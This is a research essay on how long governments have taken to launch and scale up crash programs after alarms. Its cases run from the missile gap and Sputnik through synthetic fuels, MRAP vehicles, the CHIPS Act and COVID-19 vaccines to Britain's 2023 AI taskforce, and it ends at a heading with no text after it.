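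The researcher Haydn Belfield draws a warning about AI from the missile gap and the earlier fear of a German atomic bomb. The rival had no full program in either case. He argues that both times, brilliant and well-meaning experts believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy, persuaded their government to sprint, and mainly brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner. He fears that AI researchers could make the same mistake by pushing for a sprint to AGI against a rival that isn't sprinting.

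He advises getting good evidence that the other side is racing before joining in. He also warns against secrecy, because the government classified the corrected missile estimate so highly that few people could learn the gap had disappeared. He wants experts to remember that a sprint cannot succeed without them.

Belfield is clearly right that the missile gap estimates were wrong, but his suggestion that the gap brought ICBMs forward by about five years is much less certain. Eisenhower told his council in October 1957 that the all-out American missile effort had begun after an earlier report by Killian's committee, and the Gaither panel's figures show that 80 ICBMs were already planned. The United States flew an ICBM over its full range in November 1958, so the missile gap scare is unlikely to have brought the first missiles forward by five years. The scare more likely increased the number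 of missiles, and correcting the estimates did not reverse that increase. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs in the 1960s.

### Acting before the facts are in

Defenders of the Gaither panel can reply that leaders had to decide before anyone could check the estimates of Soviet missile strength. The Soviets had tested an ICBM in August 1957, and the Americans had not yet had a successful test. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the overestimate by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The corrected estimate came 47 months after Sputnik. If the largest projection had been right, a president who waited for proof could have left American bombers exposed to attack for months.

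This is a good argument for some of the panel's proposals and a weaker one for others. Putting bombers on alert made sense whether the Soviets had four missiles or four hundred, and a president could reverse it. The better intelligence the panel asked for was also worth buying in either case. Raising the first ICBM force to 600 was harder to justify without knowing what the Soviets were building, because it was expensive, slow to undo and likely to make them build more.

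### Dates and lags

Explorer 1 has no scale-up lag because it was a single launch by an existing organization. The date Apollo reached full scale is based on NASA's total spending, which also covered other work.

| | Explorer 1 | ARPA | NASA | Education Act | Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | May 1955 (Quarles advises Eisenhower) | June 1956 (Killian testifies) | No single one | No single one | No single one |
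| Shock | October 4, 1957 (Sputnik) | October 4, 1957 | October 4, 1957 | October 4, 1957 | April 12, 1961 (Gagarin) |
| Launch decision | November 8, 1957 | November 20, 1957 (plan announced) | April 1958 (bill sent to Congress) | January 1958 (proposal to Congress) | May 25, 1961 |
| Funded program | November 8, 1957 (existing organization) | February 1958 | October 1, 1958 | September 2, 1958 (money authorized) | August 1961 |
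| First usable result | January 31, 1958 | December 1958 (communications satellite) | May 5, 1961 (first American in space) | Not comparable | July 20, 1969 |
| Full scale | Not applicable | Not applicable (soon lost its space work) | Mid-1960s, with Apollo | Not comparable | Between July 1964 and June 1965 |
| Launch lag from warning | About 30 months | About 20 months | Not dated | Not dated | Not dated |
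| Launch lag from shock | 35 days | 4 months | 12 months | 11 months | 4 months (46 from Sputnik) |
| Scale-up lag | Not applicable | Not applicable | About 6 to 7 years | Not comparable | 35 to 46 months |

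## Alarms that led to slow or abandoned programs, 1973–2024

A comparison of famous crash programs has selection bias because it leaves out the alarms that led to nothing. Its average time from alarm to launch is therefore shorter than the delay to expect after a new alarm.

### Ten alarms, four programs

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Ten alarms reach a government, and a researcher follows each of them for five years. Four lead to funded programs, after 4, 8, 14 and 34 months. The other six have led to nothing by the end of the five years. Someone who studies only the four programs finds an average launch lag of 15 months. The average for all ten is unknown, because six of the delays have no end date, but each of those six lasted at least 60 months. The average therefore cannot be lower than:

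(4 + 8 + 14 + 34 + 6 × 60) ÷ 10 = 42 months

Counting all ten alarms, instead of only the four programs, also lowers the odds of a start within a year from two in four to two in ten. If the list leaves out the program that took 34 months to start because it is too obscure, the average delay drops to under nine months.

Fifteen months is a fair estimate of the delay for someone who already knows that a program will start within five years, but nobody knows that on the day of the alarm. Governments were not necessarily wrong to forgo programs after the six alarms that led to none, since some alarms are false and some programs, perhaps including a German atomic bomb, would cost more than they are worth.

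The three American cases below all eventually received funding and are well known for their delays, so they cannot show how often alarms lead to nothing.

### Oil and the Synthetic Fuels Corporation

In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States because it was supplying Israel in a war. On November 7 President Nixon announced Project Independence, which was supposed to end the country's reliance on foreign energy by 1980. One way to do this was to make synthetic fuel, which is oil or gas made from coal or a rock called oil shale. In January 1975 President Ford set a target of a million barrels a day of synthetic fuel capacity by 1985. But the embargo had ended in March 1974, and Congress did not approve the large loan guarantees that Ford's plan needed.

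The Iranian revolution pushed up oil prices again in 1979. That July, President Carter proposed an $88 billion corporation to support alternative fuels, according to Time's *The Synthetic Fuels Corporation is mired in mismanagement*. The plan began as a proposal to make 500,000 barrels of synthetic fuel a day, the amount the military used, according to EBSCO's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation*. The Energy Security Act, which Carter signed on June 30, 1980, made that the target for 1987 and added a target of 2 million barrels a day for 1992. The launch lag was about 17 months from the revolution and 80 months from the embargo.

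Resources for the Future's *The Death of Synfuels* reports that the new Synthetic Fuels Corporation had just under $20 billion available at once, with the rest of the $88 billion to follow. But meeting the legal target for 1987 would have required ten plants of 50,000 barrels a day, and nobody had built one. Each would have cost $3.5–4.5 billion and used about 7 million tons of coal a year, with untested technology running at over 1,000°F. In February 1983, the Congressional Research Service judged that producing 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by 1987 would be a major achievement. That was 6–12% of the target. Only two major plants were under construction, with a combined capacity of 32,000 barrels a day, and Resources for the Future's *Synfuels* notes that both had been started before the Corporation existed.

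Ronald Reagan, who took office in January 1981, disliked government involvement in markets. The Corporation's managers thought of themselves as investment bankers and judged applicants by their creditworthiness. When oil prices began to fall in mid-1982, companies pulled out because they no longer expected to sell synthetic fuel at a profit. After four years the Corporation had financed two projects. Copulos (1985), writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that better energy efficiency and new oil discoveries outside the Persian Gulf had removed the sense of urgency.

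Congress cut the Corporation's spending authority by nearly half in 1984. Jim Wright, the House majority leader, had defeated attempts to abolish it, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985), but the House eventually voted 312 to 111 to end its funding, as Time reported. In December 1985 Reagan signed a bill that closed the Corporation the following April. Great Plains in North Dakota, the larger of the two early plants, had begun commercial production in late 1984, but its owners then abandoned it, leaving the Department of Energy with the plant and a $1.5 billion loan guarantee.

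Congress was probably right to give up the production targets, since plants built in a hurry would have lost money for years. Resources for the Future makes a good case that it should have kept a smaller program to learn which processes worked. The case for the small rubber program that Jesse Jones canceled in 1941 was similar. The launch lag also mattered. If Congress had funded Ford's plan in 1975, the first plants might have opened while oil was still expensive, although they would have faced the same fall in prices soon afterward.

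### The Marines' request for mine-resistant vehicles

The Humvee, the standard American military vehicle in Iraq, has a low, flat bottom that takes much of the force of a bomb exploding underneath. A mine-resistant vehicle is heavier, sits higher and has a V-shaped hull that deflects the blast. Rhodesia and South Africa had such vehicles by the 1970s. An American after-action report from the 1991 Gulf War recommended mine-resistant technology for all future tactical vehicles, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008). The after-action report circulated throughout the Army and Marine Corps, but the Pentagon bought only a few mine-resistant vehicles for peacekeeping, and in May 2001 the Army ended an effort to buy a few more.

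Insurgents began using roadside bombs in Iraq in 2003. That December the Marines asked for 27 mine-resistant vehicles for their engineers, and the first arrived ten months later. On February 17, 2005, Brigadier General Dennis Hejlik asked for 1,169 more, mostly for combat and troop transport, and described the need as immediate. The Marine Corps's purchasing command had already seen a draft of his request and found nine possible suppliers.

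In June 2005 the Commandant, the head of the Marine Corps, ordered armored Humvees to replace all other Humvees in Iraq. The staff handling Hejlik's request treated this as the solution and stopped work on the request in August. Nobody formally refused it. The council of generals that should have made the decision never received a proposal, and at its last briefing, on August 8, the staff reported that a solution was coming. The Commandant later said he had not meant to rule out mine-resistant vehicles. In November 2006 an information technology specialist closed the file.

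There was a reasonable case for the Humvees, because a factory was already producing them and most attacks in early 2005 hit vehicles from the side. Hejlik wrote in 2007 that the choice had been correct for the threat in 2005, and he told the auditors that he had expected mine-resistant vehicles within two to five years. The auditors replied that his request had clearly called for them urgently. In the summer of 2006, insurgents began planting more bombs under the road, and the armored Humvee gave poor protection against them.

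An internal Marine Corps study blamed cost and rival programs. The Associated Press reported that the vehicles could cost $1 million each and that officials saw them as a threat to lighter vehicles still years from service. The Department of Defense Inspector General put more weight on the Humvee order, but found that the staff had also discussed cost and whether such heavy vehicles suited a force that has to move quickly. Both accounts could be right, since the order gave the staff a reason to stop and their other concerns discouraged them from starting again. It also didn't help that no one had overall responsibility for the problem. The bombs threatened every service, but Hejlik's request went through the Marine Corps alone, and its staff never sent it to the joint process for urgent needs that opened in July 2005.

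Commanders in Iraq used that process in May and July 2006 to ask for 1,185 vehicles. The first contract followed in November, 21 months after Hejlik's request, according to *Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles*, a GAO official's testimony to Congress (Sullivan, 2009).

### From ten vehicles to thousands

Robert Gates became Secretary of Defense in December 2006. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *Duty*, a review of his memoir, recounts that he learned about mine-resistant (MRAP) vehicles from a newspaper article and that no senior official supported his proposal for a crash program. In May 2007 he told reporters that his attention had been caught by an article saying no Marines had died in 300 bomb attacks on the vehicles, according to Joint Base Charleston's *Up-armored vehicles save lives in attacks* (2007). On May 2 he made them the Pentagon's top purchasing priority. The Army had wanted 2,500,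 but UPI (2007) reported that it was now likely to ask for nearly 18,000. In March the Senate had voted 98–0 to add $1.5 billion for the vehicles, Gates writes in a passage quoted in Breaking Defense's *Gates on Gates* (2014).

Production then grew quickly. One company made ten vehicles in February 2007, and by March 2008 the total had reached 6,935. Sullivan attributes the speed partly to the program's DX priority rating and emergency funding, which few other programs could expect to get. But the Pentagon also used only proven technology, kept requirements to a minimum and gave contracts to nine competing companies. It ordered thousands of vehicles before operational testing began and paid to expand steel and tire production. Some companies bought steel at their own risk before they had orders.

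Even so, the companies needed time to expand production. According to Stars and Stripes' *Military running behind on MRAP goals* (2007), Force Protection, an early supplier, made 100 vehicles in July 2007 and expected to make 300 a month from January, but could not plan beyond that until it knew how many the Pentagon wanted. Each vehicle also needed radios and other equipment installed. GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008) found that the first ten vehicles waited two weeks for installation, which then took another two weeks. In April 2008 the Navy center responsible equipped 1,157 vehicles.

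Critics thought the Pentagon bought too many of the vehicles. Breaking Defense puts the cost at $50 billion or more, over twice the $22.7 billion that Sullivan reported for production up to 2009. It also argues that the vehicles had little use outside Iraq and Afghanistan. Gates recalled that most people had expected the war to end soon and leave the vehicles as surplus. Support for them weakened when casualties in Iraq fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Military thinks twice on fortified trucks*. The purchase might well have been much smaller if Gates had started a year later.

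Units reached initial operating capability with the vehicles in October 2007, 11 months after the first contract. At the same pace, a contract in August 2005 would have led to this by about July 2006, around the time that attacks from beneath vehicles began to increase, though the companies might have moved more slowly without Gates's support. Marines were four to five times less likely to be killed or injured in these vehicles than in armored Humvees, so the delay probably cost lives. The Center for Public Integrity counted 2,145 troops killed by roadside bombs and other explosives in Iraq between March 2003 and November 2008.

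### Semiconductors and the CHIPS Act

The U.S. share of the world's chipmaking capacity fell from 37% in 1990 to 10% in 2022, when the country produced none of the most advanced logic chips on a commercial scale. A global chip shortage lasted from 2020 through 2023 and affected carmakers, medical equipment companies and others, according to GAO's *Information on Projects Funded to Strengthen U.S. Supply Chain* (2025). A defense law authorized subsidies for chip factories at the start of 2021, but Congress did not fund them until the CHIPS Act, which President Biden signed on August 9, 2022. The Act provided $39 billion for factories and a 25% tax credit on investment.

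The Commerce Department needed a new office to hand out the money. It invited applications in February 2023, signed its first preliminary agreement that December and made its first final award in September 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). That award was worth $123 million. The first large one, up to $11.6 billion in grants and loans, went to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC on November 15, 2024, 27 months after the law passed and after the shortage had ended.

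Commerce announced 18 of its first 19 final awards between that day and January 17, 2025, three days before Biden left office. The approaching deadline probably sped up the awards, though officials had already spent months checking the applicants' plans and negotiating terms. A less cautious department could have paid companies sooner, but with a greater risk of funding factories that would never be finished.

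TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona around the end of 2024, according to Reuters' *TSMC begins producing 4-nanometer chips in Arizona, Raimondo says* (2025). This was the first production at a plant with a large award, but TSMC had started building in 2021, before the Act. Micron's memory-chip plant in Boise, Idaho, is a better test because Micron said the Act had made the investment possible, according to Area Development's *Micron Technology Establishes Boise, Idaho, Fab* (2022). Micron began construction in October 2023, over a year before its final award, and expects the first output in mid-2027, almost five years after the Act, I-Connect007 reports.

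Slow funding was only one reason for delays. TSMC postponed its first Arizona plant because it could not find enough workers to install the equipment. Micron pushed back a plant in New York from 2028 to 2030, and the county government blamed shortages of labor and supplies. Intel delayed its Ohio plant from 2026 to 2030, citing market demand.

In March 2025 President Trump urged Congress to repeal the Act. Congress kept it and raised the tax credit to 35%, but the administration changed how the program worked. In August 2025 it took a 9.9% stake in Intel and dropped the company's remaining construction milestones. Commerce also canceled $7.8 billion in awards from a separate research fund, according to GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026). By April 2026 Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion of its $31.2 billion in direct awards to companies, and $7.9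 billion of the payments went to Intel. Other companies had completed 24 milestones and were working on 125 more.

The synthetic fuels program lost its customers when oil prices fell, but market conditions have improved for the chip factories. Demand for AI chips led TSMC to bring its second Arizona plant forward from 2028 to 2027.

### Were these emergencies?

None of these problems threatened the United States as Germany and Japan did in 1942, so one could argue that they shouldn't be compared with the wartime programs. The comparison is weak for oil and chips. Higher prices encouraged people to use less oil and companies to find more, and the chip shortage ended without the new factories. The CHIPS Act was also closer to an industrial subsidy than a crash program, since it was meant to rebuild an industry over many years. The comparison is stronger for mine-resistant vehicles, because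 the country was at war and roadside bombs had caused about three-quarters of its combat casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan by July 2008.

Even if the objection were correct, the short launch lags after Pearl Harbor and Hiroshima would apply only to shocks of that kind. They would be a poor guide to how a government will respond to an alarm before such a shock. The synthetic rubber program, for example, received funding 36 months after the warning but only five weeks after Pearl Harbor.

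The scale-up lags remain useful in either case because they depend less on how frightened people are. GAO estimates that a new chip plant takes two to five years to start operating. Urgency could shorten the permitting, but companies would still have to build the plant and install its equipment. Companies scaled up production of the mine-resistant vehicles in about a year because they already had working designs.

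The table's minimum scale-up lag for synthetic fuels runs until the Corporation closed, but this does not imply that the program would have reached full scale later.

| | Synthetic fuels | Mine-resistant vehicles | Semiconductors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | No single one | February 17, 2005 (Hejlik's request) | No single one |
| Shock | October 1973 (embargo); early 1979 (Iranian revolution) | No single one | 2020 (shortage begins) |
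| Launch decision | July 1979 (Carter's proposal) | February 2007 (production approved); May 2, 2007 (top priority) | August 9, 2022 |
| Funded program | June 30, 1980 | February to May 2007 | August 9, 2022 (law); November 15, 2024 (first large award) |
| First usable result | Spring 1984 (a coal-gas power project in California) | October 2007 | About the end of 2024 (plant begun before the law) |
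| Full scale | Never | About April 2008 | Not by April 2026 |
| Launch lag from warning | Not dated | 24 to 27 months | Not dated |
| Launch lag from shock | 80 months (embargo); about 17 months (revolution) | Not dated | About 20 to 31 months (47 to 58 to the first large award) |
| Scale-up lag | At least 69 months | About 11 to 14 months | At least 44 months from the law (17 from the first large award) |
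| Censored? | Yes: the government closed the Corporation before it reached full scale | No: the program reached full scale | Yes: companies are still building, and the last milestones run to 2033 |

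## COVID-19 vaccines, 2020–2021

By the spring of 2020 COVID-19 was killing thousands of Americans a week, so the country's leaders didn't need persuading that they faced an emergency. The United States authorized a vaccine eleven months after the viral genome was published. The previous record for a new vaccine was four years, according to a New York Times editorial that Gross and Sampat quote. The federal program, Operation Warp Speed, deserves more credit for the number of doses than for the speed of the first vaccine, because the company that finished first took no development money from it.

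### From the genome to Operation Warp Speed

Chinese researchers published the genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, 2020 (January 11 in China). By January 13, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had chosen a vaccine design. The US health secretary declared a public health emergency on January 31, according to GAO's *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022). On February 9, White House economic adviser Peter Navarro wrote a memo calling for an immediate "Manhattan Project" for vaccines, which would pursue several candidates at once with funding that could shift to the most promising.

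Congress provided the first money before the country shut down. A law signed on March 6, 2020 gave $8.3 billion to the pandemic response, including about $3 billion for research on vaccines, treatments and tests. President Trump declared a national emergency on March 13. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on March 16, and three days later California became the first state to order all its residents to stay at home.

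Most of the vaccine money went through the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a small agency that Congress created in 2006 to pay for late-stage work on emergency drugs and vaccines. On March 30, 2020, the health department announced $456 million for Janssen, Johnson & Johnson's vaccine company. On April 16 it announced up to $483 million for Moderna, though GAO puts that agreement at $430 million.

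The government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the health and defense departments, on May 15. Some accounts date it to April, when the press first reported the plan. May 15 is the better date because by then the program had leaders, a goal and billions of dollars from Congress. Moncef Slaoui, a former executive of the drug company GSK, led the scientific work, and General Gustave Perna ran the logistics.

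Moderna and Pfizer (with its German partner BioNTech) both began their final trials on July 27, 2020, and announced their results in mid-November. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized Pfizer's vaccine for emergency use on December 11, Moderna's on December 18 and Janssen's on February 27, 2021, according to GAO's *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021). The table gives the lags in days.

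| Trigger | First appropriation (March 6) | Johnson & Johnson contract (March 30) | Operation Warp Speed (May 15) | First authorization (December 11) | 300 million doses distributed (about April 30, 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome, January 10 | 56 | 80 | 126 | 336 | 476 |
| Public health emergency, January 31 | 35 | 59 | 105 | 315 | 455 |
| National emergency, March 13 | −7 | 17 | 63 | 273 | 413 |
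| First statewide shutdown, March 19 | −13 | 11 | 57 | 267 | 407 |

The genome gave scientists a target but didn't show how far the virus would spread, so its publication was not quite a warning. January 31, when the US declared a public health emergency, is a safer starting date because the warning had clearly reached people who could act by then. Counting only to May 15, when Operation Warp Speed was announced, makes the government look slower than it was. The federal agency BARDA already had staff and legal powers, so it could fund Johnson & Johnson 11 days after California's stay-at-home order without waiting for a new organization.

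Still, the government took 96 days to launch the "Manhattan Project" Navarro had asked for. An earlier start would not have given Moderna a vaccine design any sooner, but work could have begun earlier on the factories and supplies that later limited the number of doses.

### Paying before anyone knew what would work

Vaccine companies normally finish most of one step before starting the next, partly because each trial costs more than the last and may fail. GAO's *Accelerated COVID-19 Vaccine Development Status and Efforts to Address Manufacturing Challenges* (2021) describes how COVID-19 vaccine developers overlapped these steps while Warp Speed took on much of the financial risk.

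The program backed six vaccines of three types. All of them train the immune system to recognize the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter human cells. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines give cells instructions for making the spike. Viral-vector vaccines deliver the instructions inside a different, harmless virus, and protein vaccines contain the spike itself. Manufacturers can make all six without growing the coronavirus.

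If each type of vaccine had a 50% chance of working, independently of the others, backing three types would give an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) that at least one worked. The same calculation would overstate the chance of success for six vaccines of one type, because they might all fail for the same reason.

By GAO's account, the first production awards covered 100 million doses from each company:

| Company | Type | First production award | Payments before authorization? | Available in the US by January 2022? |
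|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion (July 2020) | No | Yes |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion (August) | Yes | Yes |
| Janssen | Viral vector | $1 billion (August) | Yes | Yes |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion (October) | Yes | No |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion (July) | Yes | No |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | $1.8 billion (July) | Yes | No |

More than half the value of these awards, $4.6 billion of $8.75 billion, went to companies whose vaccines were still unavailable to Americans a year after the first authorization. The government could end the contracts early, so it may not have paid the full amounts.

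*The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) argues that such spending makes sense in a crisis, when doing too little does far more harm than doing too much. It cites an estimate by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers that put US economic and health losses through 2021 at $16 trillion. Warp Speed and its successor had committed at least $20 billion by March 2021, so preventing about an eighth of 1% of those losses would have justified the spending. The total later passed $30 billion, according to a draft audit described by Rappler.

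The companies saved more time by overlapping their trials. Phase 1 usually tests safety on fewer than 100 people, phase 2 adds more volunteers, and phase 3 tests whether the vaccine works in a much larger group. One company told GAO that it would normally spend about six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but this time it spent three weeks. All five companies that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 started it before finishing phase 1. At least three of the six companies also began human trials before completing some animal studies.

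The vaccine developers still ran small safety trials, and the FDA had about two months of follow-up data on the phase 3 volunteers before it authorized the first two vaccines. But one company chose a dose that was likely to work without taking time to find the lowest effective one, so it may have used more vaccine per person than necessary while supplies were short.

Phase 3 was also quick because the virus was spreading fast that autumn. Researchers can't compare a vaccine with a placebo until enough volunteers have fallen ill. In Pfizer's trial of about 43,000 people, there were 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. The groups were the same size, so the vaccine prevented 1 − 8/162, or 95%, of cases.

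### Contracts and priority ratings

Purchase guarantees assured the companies of a buyer. Moderna's contract paid $12.25 a dose, plus $3 a dose if FDA authorized the vaccine by January 31, 2021. Moderna met the deadline and earned a $300 million bonus. The government could also buy up to 400 million more doses at $16.50 each. Most of the contracts were flexible agreements, exempt from many of the usual purchasing rules. Pentagon officials told GAO that direct access to senior leaders cut months from the process. The main Pentagon office was also understaffed, with only 10 to 12 employees directly supporting the program until about May 2021, when it got permission to add about 75.

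All six companies had priority ratings under the Defense Production Act, and by December 2020 officials had also rated 18 supply contracts. One factory was waiting 4 to 12 weeks for items that had usually been ready to ship within a week. The ratings helped another company get fats, bags and filters.

But a rating does not create more supplies. By March 2021, officials reported that rated orders were beginning to make it harder for makers of other medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine, to get supplies. In the program's handbook, officials described the Act as "not a miracle solution" and recommended building more manufacturing capacity before the next emergency.

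### The 300-million-dose target

When Trump announced the program, Slaoui said he was confident of delivering "a few hundred million doses" by the end of 2020. John Avellanet, a manufacturing consultant, told Michigan Public (2021) that this was "a fantasy". The health department's website gave a looser target of 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021.

The program had shipped about 12.4 million doses, or 4% of the target, by December 30, according to Axios' *Federal watchdog finds lack of data, resources impede COVID response* (2021). GAO reports that companies had released 63.7 million by January 31, and its April report puts the total at 226 million by March 29. *U.S. administers 228.7 million doses of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021) reports that the government had distributed 290.7 million by April 25, and CIDRAP's *In US, 100 million now vaccinated against COVID-19* reports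 that the total passed 300 million around April 30. The program therefore missed Slaoui's date by about four months.

Companies released an average of 8 million doses a week from December to mid-February and 24 million a week from February 22 to March 29. Officials explained that output is hard to predict because vaccine manufacturing is complex and often depends on living material.

The government also prepared poorly for getting doses into people. It had aimed to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of 2020, but health workers had given only 2.8 million first doses by then, according to Law360's *Watchdog 'Deeply Troubled' By Gaps In Feds' Vaccine Rollout*. State officials told GAO that they often did not know how many doses would arrive or when. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) provided about $340 million to help states and other jurisdictions prepare, less than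 3% of the $13 billion that the health and defense departments committed to vaccines in 2020. Health workers gave the 300 millionth dose around June 5, 2021, according to Reuters' *U.S. administers 301.6 million doses of COVID-19 vaccines*.

### What Warp Speed can take credit for

The vaccines were developed quickly partly because scientists had done much of the research before the pandemic. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that changing one of the building blocks of mRNA reduces the inflammation it causes. In 2013 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, gave Moderna a grant of up to $24.6 million to develop its mRNA technology.

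Scientists had also studied the spike proteins of two related viruses, SARS and MERS. By 2017 an NIH team and its partners had found that two small changes hold the spike in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell, which gives the immune system a better target. Moderna and Pfizer used these changes. For the large trials, NIH combined four existing networks, built mostly for HIV research, to find volunteers and clinics.

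Gross and Sampat compare the publication of the virus's genome to the British mission that brought the magnetron to the United States in 1940. The comparison fits mRNA vaccines well, because the technology was nearly ready and the genome supplied what was missing. Warp Speed did not pay for any of this earlier work, and Moderna's first trial began two months before the program started.

The United States would probably have had a vaccine in December 2020 even if Warp Speed had funded no development. Pfizer won authorization a week before Moderna. It had signed its US purchase contract in July 2020, four months after it began developing the vaccine, and the government owed it nothing until the FDA authorized the vaccine and Pfizer delivered doses. The German government granted Pfizer's partner, BioNTech, up to €375 million that September.

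The US government would have had far fewer doses in early 2021 if it had not funded vaccine development. In the four weeks to March 27, 2021, it distributed an average of 21.1 million doses a week, of which Pfizer made 11 million, Moderna 8.9 million and Janssen 1.2 million. Almost half the supply came from Moderna and Janssen, whose development the government had funded. Janssen's parent company could probably have financed its own development, but Moderna had never brought a product to market and might have struggled to finance a huge trial and new production lines at the same time. Pfizer also benefited from a guaranteed sale and a priority rating.

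The government gave up some control by staying out of Pfizer's development. Officials could not station staff in Pfizer's plants, although they did with the other five companies. They also failed to get a clause that would have let another manufacturer make the vaccine if Pfizer stopped.

### A narrow response

Warp Speed resembled OSRD's wartime research effort in backing several routes at once and paying for production before it had proof. But OSRD worked on dozens of problems, while the pandemic response concentrated on vaccines. Gross and Sampat calculate that BARDA's COVID contracts came to $26.5 billion by the spring of 2021, about three-quarters of it for vaccines. By then, NIH had spent roughly $4 billion. Gross and Sampat found no body that decided which questions about masks, school closures or transmission most needed an answer, commissioned the research and turned the results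 into advice. OSRD also had one main customer, the military, which could tell researchers what it needed and order its own people to use the results.

Testing was slow from the start. The CDC sent state laboratories a test with a faulty component in early February 2020, and for weeks few of them could use it. Axios reported that almost a year later, GAO was still finding incomplete and inconsistent test data from the states.

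Many American trials of COVID-19 treatments duplicated each other by testing the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, and they competed for a limited number of patients. In Britain, a single large trial called RECOVERY compared several treatments in hospitals across the country. By mid-June 2020 it had shown that hydroxychloroquine did not help hospital patients and that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

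NIH had programs to coordinate treatment trials and speed up the development of tests, and these did not have to compete with vaccines for money. Less than 1% of the nearly $3 trillion that the U.S. government had spent on the pandemic by March 2021 went to research on vaccines and treatments. The government could therefore have spent more on treatments and tests even if a vaccine was worth more than anything else. In 2022 Gross and Sampat judged Warp Speed the most successful part of the response and thought that dozens of other problems might have benefited from a similar effort.

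### Britain's Vaccine Taskforce

Britain announced its Vaccine Taskforce on April 17, 2020, 25 days after its first national lockdown began. On May 16 it named Kate Bingham, an investor in drug companies, as chair. The next day the government announced a deal with AstraZeneca for 100 million doses of a vaccine. Researchers at Oxford University had designed the vaccine using the same viral vector they had used for a MERS vaccine. The taskforce had a leader, a mandate and a large contract 55 days after the lockdown began. The United States took almost exactly as long to reach the same point after its first statewide shutdown.

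The taskforce spread its orders even more widely than Warp Speed. By late 2020 it had secured more than 350 million doses of seven vaccines, over five doses per person. One of the seven was made from killed virus, a type that Warp Speed had not funded. The government canceled that order in 2021.

British regulators authorized Pfizer's vaccine on December 2, nine days before the FDA did, and Oxford's on December 30. In May, ministers had said that up to 30 million doses of the Oxford vaccine might be ready by September, a forecast about as unrealistic as Slaoui's.

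Britain did better at administering doses. About 15 million people had received a first dose by mid-February 2021, ten weeks after the first injection. A national health service with central patient records made this easier than it was for American states. Britain also delayed second doses by up to 12 weeks so that more people could get a first dose sooner.

The similar launch lags are weaker evidence than two independent cases would be, because both countries faced the same virus and drew on the same research.

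### Dates and lags

The United States reached full scale between late February 2021, when weekly vaccine output jumped, and the distribution of the 300 millionth dose. Britain reached it in the month when daily vaccinations first passed 800,000.

| | United States: Operation Warp Speed | Britain: Vaccine Taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | January 31, 2020 (public health emergency) | January 30, 2020 (World Health Organization declares an international emergency) |
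| Shock | March 13–19, 2020 (national emergency and first statewide shutdown) | March 23, 2020 (national lockdown) |
| Launch decision | By May 15, 2020 | April 17, 2020 |
| Funded program | May 15, 2020 (first large development contract March 30) | May 17, 2020 |
| First usable result | December 14, 2020 (first injections outside trials) | December 8, 2020 (first injections outside trials) |
| Full scale | Late February to late April 2021 | March 2021 |
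| Launch lag from warning | 15 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Launch lag from shock | 8 to 9 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Scale-up lag | 9 to 11.5 months | About 10 months |

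## How fast governments have reacted to advances in AI, 2022–2026

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. It modeled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, much as Operation Warp Speed had copied the Manhattan Project. Most of the American measures of 2026 included neither a new organization nor funding with a specific date, so one can measure only how long the government took to issue an order.

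### Britain's £100 million

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The release reasonably counts as a shock, because anyone with a web browser could see what the technology did. In March 2023 the British government said it would create an AI taskforce. It announced £100 million for the taskforce on April 24, 145 days after ChatGPT's release, and named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair on June 18, 200 days after the release. The Vaccine Taskforce had a leader and a large contract only 55 days after the first COVID-19 lockdown.

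When ministers announced the money, they gave ChatGPT as an example of the technology they had in mind. ChatGPT probably influenced the decision, though they might have funded something similar without it.

The taskforce's purpose changed after it was funded. In April 2023 the government wanted "sovereign" British capability, which meant infrastructure for foundation models and ways to use them in public services. By the autumn it had renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the staff were mainly preparing to test companies' models for dangerous abilities. On November 2, 337 days after ChatGPT's release, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute during an international summit at Bletchley Park. The institute published its first test results, for five models, in May 2024. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

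The £100 million was a serious budget for testing models but not for building them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so Britain's budget might have paid for one such model. Britain had a funded program for evaluating AI within seven months of ChatGPT's release, but it never had a crash program to build AGI. Even the testing depended on companies agreeing to share their models.

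### The Genesis Mission

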